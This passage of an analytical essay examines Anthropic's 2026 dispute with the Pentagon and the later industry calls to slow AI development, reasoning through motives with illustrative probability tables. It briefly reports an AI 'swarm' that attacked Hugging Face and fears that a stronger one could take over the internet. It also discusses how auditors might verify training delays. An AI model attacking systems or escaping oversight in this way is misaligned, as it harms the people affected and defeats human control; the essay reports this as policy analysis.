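Anthropic risked much more than the $200 million agreement. It told Lin's court that the full designation could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to give a high estimate, since it was asking the court for urgent protection. But more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with a federal agency.

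Anthropic also faced legal risk. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out, and the government could have used the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude.

The gains are harder to measure. The dispute reportedly helped Claude overtake ChatGPT in app downloads in March, according to The American Conservative. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, among those who supported it in court. Those employees had no obvious reason to help a competitor unless they agreed with it, though, like other outsiders, they couldn't see the private negotiations. Their support suggests that the stand made Anthropic more attractive to recruits, but there are no hiring figures to confirm this.

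When Anthropic refused on February 26, two days after learning of Hegseth's threat, it couldn't have known that downloads would soar. Suppose the designation would cost it $3 billion, and it saw a 25% chance that Hegseth would follow through and the courts would let him. Its expected loss from refusing was then $750 million. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so a company that cared nothing about the two limits would have refused only if it expected to gain about three million extra subscribers for a year, or more after counting the cost of serving them.

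If Anthropic saw only a 5% chance that Hegseth would carry out his threat, about 625,000 subscribers would have been enough to offset the expected loss. Its refusal is therefore strong evidence of principle only if its leaders took the threat seriously.

An indifferent company might also have refused because it feared being blamed if Claude killed the wrong people. Even a sincere refusal would show only that Anthropic will defend two narrow limits at considerable risk, not that it would stop training a dangerous model. In the same week, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

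### Putting numbers on the explanations

An outsider might start with three explanations: Anthropic acted on principle alone, it acted on principle while also expecting to benefit, or it staged the dispute with the Pentagon. The table groups the emails, the punishments the government carried out and the months of hostile litigation into one item of evidence, the "later record". All the figures are illustrative.

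| Explanation | Probability at the start | Chance of the later record | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle alone | 30% | 50% | 31.5% |
| Principle with advantage | 65% | 50% | 68.3% |
| Arranged | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |

If the dispute was real, the estimated chance that it would produce this record is only 50%, because the two sides might have settled early. The estimate falls to 2% if the dispute was staged, because the people staging it would have had to fake the emails, accept real damage and keep up the pretense in two courts.

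The probability that the dispute was staged falls from 5% to about 0.2%. The other two explanations stay in the same ratio, 30 to 65, because the record is equally likely under both.

The 2% is debatable, since skilled plotters might leave a more convincing record. The next table shows the final probability that the dispute was staged using other figures, with the 50% for a real dispute unchanged.

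| Probability of "arranged" at the start | If an arranged quarrel had a 2% chance of leaving this record | 10% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 4% | 17% | 33% |

Even an outsider who initially saw a 50% chance that the dispute was staged, and who thought a staged dispute was half as likely as a real one to produce this record, should now think it probably wasn't staged. The same conclusion holds for every combination of assumptions in the table.

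But these three explanations leave out the one closest to Poulson's suspicion, that Anthropic cared only about the marketing, not the limits. Suppose an outsider gives this explanation a 20% probability and reduces the others in proportion. If a company with that motive had a 20% chance of refusing and continuing to fight as Anthropic did, the probability of pure marketing falls to about 10%. If the chance was 40%, because the publicity looked valuable and the threat looked empty, the probability falls only to 17%. The evidence against pure marketing is therefore much weaker than the evidence against a staged conflict.

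### The same questions for OpenAI

OpenAI announced its deal so soon after the deadline that it had almost certainly been talking to the Pentagon beforehand. Buyers often approach a second supplier when talks with the first are failing, and Hegseth had told Amodei on February 24 that he had "many other vendors to choose from", so the early talks don't by themselves show a plot to push Anthropic out. A plot would have required the Pentagon to reject Anthropic whatever it offered. Five days after OpenAI announced its deal, Michael was still telling Amodei that they were very close to an agreement, which would be odd if the Pentagon had promised OpenAI to shut Anthropic out.

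Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, although it let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes. If those protections bind the Pentagon as tightly as Anthropic's limits would have, the Pentagon gave OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic. That would support Lin's view that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. If the protections only restate existing law, OpenAI accepted the terms that Anthropic had rejected. Amodei took the second view in a memo to his staff, calling the safeguards "safety theater", but OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's customer.

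Altman conceded within days that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. The change followed a public backlash, so it shows more clearly that OpenAI responds to pressure than what the company would have done without any. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon shouldn't designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which was decent of a rival but didn't require OpenAI to give up the contract.

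OpenAI's decision to take the deal is only weak evidence of its intentions. An indifferent company would have taken it, but a sincere one might have too, if it thought it could protect people better by supplying the Pentagon than by refusing, or if it wanted to calm the dispute, as Altman said he did. The decision is also less informative than Anthropic's refusal, because OpenAI risked much less.

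### What did the Pentagon want?

The Pentagon's official reason was that Anthropic might tamper with Claude. If officials had feared sabotage, we would expect them to remove Claude as quickly as they could and stop dealing with the company. Instead, Hegseth allowed the military to use Claude for up to six more months, Michael kept negotiating, and Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply the model. The government also conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden.

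The appeals court still found a risk that met the broader law's definition. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Anthropic can change those restrictions in each new version. The majority held that the law doesn't require a bad motive, so its ruling doesn't show that officials expected deliberate sabotage.

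A wish for control explains more, because it would lead the Pentagon to set a deadline and replace a supplier that refused to give up its limits. But it doesn't explain why Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. That ban makes more sense as punishment, or as a warning to other suppliers. Trump's description of Anthropic's staff as "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" also point to punishment, though officials who mainly wanted control might have used the same insults to pressure the company.

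The Pentagon gave up a model it valued, but Hegseth and Michael did not bear that loss personally, and they may have gained politically by looking tough. Outsiders could learn more about their motives from the full text of OpenAI's contract. If it contains limits as strict as the two that Anthropic wanted, the Pentagon's insistence on control can't explain why it treated the two companies so differently.

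## Worked case: the calls to slow AI development in late 2026

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic defended two limits on how one customer could use Claude, but it didn't have to build anything more slowly. In the autumn of 2026, leaders of several AI companies said the whole industry should slow down, and on November 30 Anthropic announced that it had put off a training run. This episode bears more directly than the dispute on what a company would do if safety became expensive.

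### From a staff petition to a training delay

In July, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists objections to the request, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. In early September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

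On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Amodei wrote that the second might need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

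Other leading companies endorsed the call that month. The subscribers' antitrust suit names OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google alongside Anthropic. Olson reported that much of the public reaction was distrustful. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour when he ought to stop.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more specific proposal, which Stanciuc (2026) reported on November 23 in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity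 until they got better at understanding and monitoring their models.

Two announcements followed on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law and described what Anthropic was already doing, including the delay. Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved, and a company would have to prove its safeguards before each step up. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even perfectly aligned AI that is vastly beyond our understanding "may also be beyond our control".

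Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. On December 7, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that Altman was again asking companies to agree on limits, this time on how fast AI can improve itself.

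### Statements, proposals and sacrifices

| Date (2026) | Act | Type |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees ask for a coordinated slowdown | Statement |
| September | Other companies endorse Amodei's call | Statement |
| September 12 | Anthropic promises outside evaluators access like an employee's | Unilateral cost |
| September 12 and November 30 | Amodei calls for common limits and a law | Proposal that binds everyone |
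| November | OpenAI publishes its perplexity figures | Unilateral cost |
| November 30 | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Proposal that binds everyone |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces the training delay, a 14-day wait and staff transfers | Unilateral cost |
| December 4 | Anthropic publishes its own figures | Unilateral cost |
| December 7 | Altman repeats his call for limits | Proposal that binds everyone |

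The endorsements were cheap talk, since no company had to change its training schedule to make one.

A company that proposes a limit for everyone loses something only if the others accept. Suppose OpenAI expected a common limit to cost it $10 billion and saw a 5% chance that its rivals would agree. The expected cost of its proposal was then $500 million. A company that was certain of refusal could propose even the strictest limit at no expected cost.

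Sincere companies have reason to make such proposals too. Axios compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Since both sincere and insincere companies would make these proposals, outsiders can't use them to tell which companies are sincere.

OpenAI gave something up by publishing its figures. Pachocki wrote that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But the figures also made OpenAI look strong shortly before a planned share sale. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the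 previous four years. Anthropic gave up less by publishing Kaplan's figures, because its main rival had already published its own.

### How much time the delay and the wait would buy

Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

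The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much each step would delay more dangerous AI. The table gives its median estimates, from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The group is very uncertain about them.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| One training run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up as progress accelerates | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
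| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively |

A six-week delay shrinks to a few days because Anthropic's researchers keep working. They can test better training methods in small experiments and use them when the large run starts, so the January model should be better than the November one would have been. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei concedes this in a footnote but thinks the research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Lifland's median implies that the research will make up nearly all of the delay, though he suspects his model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei and Lifland may also be measuring different things, since a product can arrive weeks late without dangerous abilities arriving much later.

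The wait would do more because it interrupts the process that worries Amodei most, in which each new model speeds up work on the next. Even so, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. He has revised his metaphor so that the driver now offers to slow only to 85. He assumes that dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away once AI starts rapidly improving itself. Six waits would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

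### Costly to the company, small in effect

The delay could still be expensive for Anthropic. Customers compare its models with its rivals', and Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year, or about $8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would raise revenue by 20%, a six-week delay would cost the company about $1.6 billion in revenue, plus the business of any customers who left for good. Anthropic could offset part of the loss by using the idle computers to serve customers or improve existing models.

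The cost Anthropic expected matters more for judging its sincerity than the two or three days do, because a company that didn't care about safety would dislike losing $1.6 billion however long the delay postponed danger. The length of the postponement matters more to an official deciding whether voluntary restraint is enough, and by Lifland's estimate it is nowhere near enough.

The effect is still relevant to sincerity, because a company that mainly wanted to reduce danger would look for the most safety it could get for its money. Anthropic said it wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (getting it to behave as intended). Lifland's estimate doesn't measure either benefit. If the six weeks prevented a theft, they would be valuable even if dangerous abilities arrived no later. Outsiders should therefore ask in January what Anthropic can do to protect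 and align the model that it couldn't do in November.

The 14-day wait is better evidence of the limits of Anthropic's restraint. Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be a sensible rule for everyone, so the difference of 46 to 76 days is a rough measure of the extra waiting the company won't do alone. That fits its decision in February to drop its general promise to pause.

Investors didn't treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offering price the week before, but rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on November 30, according to Reuters (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). The rise added about $1.8 billion on paper to each founder's holding. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and the founders couldn't have counted on the rise when they chose to delay. But the rise should make outsiders less sure that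 the delay was a sacrifice.

### Why would a company slow down?

Fear of the technology explains a good deal. Amodei named two events that had changed his mind, and outsiders can check both. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI's figures support his claim that progress has sped up. Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building and running its most advanced models to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier. Such people are scarce, and few customers would notice the transfer, so it is better evidence of real concern than another essay would be.

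Critics reply that a frightened company would do far more. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to force them to race. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) defends the company with an example. Anthropic's leaders might put the chance of a good outcome at 80% if they build the technology and 60% if a rival does, in which case stopping alone would seem to them to make a good outcome less likely. A frightened company with that belief would be expected to do what Anthropic did, taking small steps alone and asking everybody to take large ones. But the belief is convenient for a company that profits by continuing, and nobody outside can check either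 estimate.

A company that wanted to protect its lead might also ask everyone to slow down, but it would be unlikely to delay its own training, because that would give rivals time to catch up. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic plans to race until it has the most capable AI it can control, and then pause to use up its lead on safety research. It predicts that this lead will be less than a month. If so, Anthropic could lose first place by delaying for six weeks.

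Some of the proposals fit a desire to protect a lead better than others. A limit on speed preserves the leader's advantage, while a limit on ability lets rivals catch up. Perplexity doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model by rewarding good results. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining results but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. A perplexity limit would therefore favor companies that are good at reinforcement learning. Kaplan made a similar criticism, and Pachocki himself had listed progress outside pretraining among the problems with his idea. He might have hidden that problem if the proposal were only a trick to hold back rivals.

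The stock-market listing explains the September essay better than it explains the November delay. Anthropic was about to file for its share sale in September, and a reputation for responsibility may have attracted some buyers. By November 30 it had sold the shares and raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). If the company had expected the delay to please investors, it would have had good reason to announce it before the sale. It may have expected them to dislike the news and kept quiet until they had paid. That would make the delay look like a greater sacrifice and the company look less candid. Amodei wrote only that Anthropic had made the decision "recently", so a dated record would help establish whether it came before the sale.

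A shortage of money is the weakest explanation, because Anthropic had just completed the largest share sale on record. Computing power is harder to rule out. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished training one set of models and would spend the next weeks refining them, as it would have done anyway. Such a gap is plausible because Anthropic had released new models in September, October and November. Amodei also wrote that the delay was "primarily" for security and alignment, so the company may have had other reasons too.

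But a false story about the delay would be fairly risky. Many employees must know whether Anthropic had planned a run for November, and METR has people inside the company. Now that Anthropic is listed, securities law adds the risk of lawsuits and paid informants. Anthropic is therefore less likely to have invented the November plan, though it might still have exaggerated how firm the plan was.

Pressure from staff and government probably mattered too. Employees had signed the July petition, Coxon had resigned, and Bengio had urged others to follow. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. But a company trying to prevent a strict law would be unlikely to ask for one that let the government block its models, unless it expected something worse.

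Anthropic's earlier lobbying gives the suspicion some support. In October someone leaked a bill the company had drafted. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. On November 30 Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Critics may have changed the company's mind, or the draft may never have been its final position. Staff pressure and fear are also hard to separate, since employees apply the pressure because they are afraid.

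On balance, fear and pressure explain the sequence best, but an ordinary gap between training runs could explain part of the delay. Suppose that 75% of the companies that would give up substantial profit for safety would have acted as Anthropic did on November 30, compared with 40% of other companies. An outsider who was 20% confident that Anthropic belonged to the first group should then become 32% confident.

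### Two announcements in one day

The Next Web published *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) about five hours after Axios first reported Amodei's essay. The companies might have coordinated secretly, reacted independently to the same events, or watched each other and responded.

Both companies had seen the Hugging Face break-in and the acceleration of their own research, and both were preparing for a new Congress. OpenAI had also been thinking along these lines for months. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, it had tied the pace of its development to new safeguards. All this would explain why both companies spoke in the same season, but not why they chose the same day.

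There is direct evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to each other. When Pachocki wrote in November about the need for shared safety measures, he linked to Amodei's September essay, and Kaplan answered Pachocki with figures of the same kind. OpenAI may have already had its November 30 proposal ready and published it once Amodei's essay appeared, so that Anthropic wouldn't get all the attention. In that case, the essay would have influenced when OpenAI published its proposal but not what the proposal argued.

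Several facts count against a secret agreement. Days earlier, the two companies were quarreling in public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) describes Amodei rejecting the charge as "absurd" while Altman warned about people losing "agency and control". Their announcements also differed, since Anthropic delayed a training run and OpenAI proposed no similar delay. The companies could have staged these differences, but if they had secretly agreed to slow down together, each would have wanted proof that the other was slowing down, and on December 4 Kaplan was still debating how to measure a slowdown.

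The timing adds little to the case for collusion, as a rough calculation shows. If each company had picked one of the 20 weekdays in a four-week period at random, the chance of both picking the same day would have been 5%. We can assume that a secret agreement and a deliberate response would each produce a same-day announcement 30% of the time, since conspirators might prefer to space theirs out.

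| Explanation | Probability before considering the timing | Chance of the same day | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret agreement | 5% | 30% | 9% |
| One company responding to the other | 45% | 30% | 77% |
| Separate reactions to shared information | 50% | 5% | 14% |

Messages in which the companies discussed the date or exchanged drafts would be much better evidence of collusion. The antitrust suit might produce some if a judge allows it to reach discovery.

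### Predictions that can fail

In June, after an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". He thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The six-week delay seems to count against this, though a company that keeps up its research is arguably still going at nearly full speed. Giansiracusa didn't say what conduct would prove him wrong.

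Mowshowitz did better because he said in advance what conduct would count against his view. He promised to admit his mistake publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. But he didn't attach numbers to "extended" or "significant", so he and a defender of Anthropic could disagree about whether six weeks is enough. After the delay, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

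He could tighten the test by requiring a delay of at least three months that cost Anthropic at least 5% of its annual revenue, and by naming someone outside the company to judge whether the test was met. A six-week delay would fail. Admirers should make the same kind of promise. Someone who calls the delay proof of Anthropic's sincerity could agree to withdraw the claim if the company drops its 14-day wait within a year.

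### What to look for in 2027

| By when | What outsiders might see | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | The run starts, and an outside evaluator describes specific improvements in security | Anthropic used the delay for its stated purpose |
| January 31 | The run starts, and nobody can say what improved | An ordinary gap between runs becomes more likely |
| March 31 | Anthropic extends the delay although a rival has released a stronger model | Fear that survives competition |
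| March 31 | Anthropic's financial reports mention late chips or a lack of computing power in late 2026 | A shortage, at least in part |
| June 30 | Anthropic lobbies for a bill with a 60- to 90-day wait and no broad override of state law | Fear, and willingness to accept a binding limit |
| June 30 | Either company supports only limits that its rivals would reach first | Protection of a lead |
| September 30 | OpenAI names a figure for its limit and holds back a model that would cross it | More than a proposal made in the expectation of refusal |
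| December 31 | The 14-day wait lapses after Congress loses interest or worried staff leave | Pressure rather than conviction |

Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be informative because the company would know by then what it had lost in the first six weeks. Starting on time could mean either that the security work succeeded or that the company had always planned to begin in January.

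Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic really gave up a November start and a 50% chance that it only relabeled a normal gap. The chance that an outside evaluator will describe concrete security improvements by the end of January might be 70% in the first case and 20% in the second. Such a description should raise the outsider's estimate that Anthropic really gave up a November start to 78%. If January passes without one, the estimate should fall to 27%.

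The wait is harder to check than the delay, because it concerns what employees do with a model inside the company. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a hash of each new model version before the waiting period begins. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, so the company couldn't later swap in a different version and claim it had finished waiting.

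The hash would establish the date but wouldn't prove that researchers left the model alone for two weeks. To check this, an evaluator would need records of who used the model and for what, which METR's team may be able to see. The evaluator would also need to know who decides whether a model "advances the frontier" and when its training counts as finished, since Anthropic could avoid much of the wait by defining either term narrowly.

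A perplexity limit would need similar checks. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit while being as dangerous as one that broke it. If OpenAI names a figure in 2027, outsiders should check who chooses the test text and whether the limit also covers reinforcement learning.
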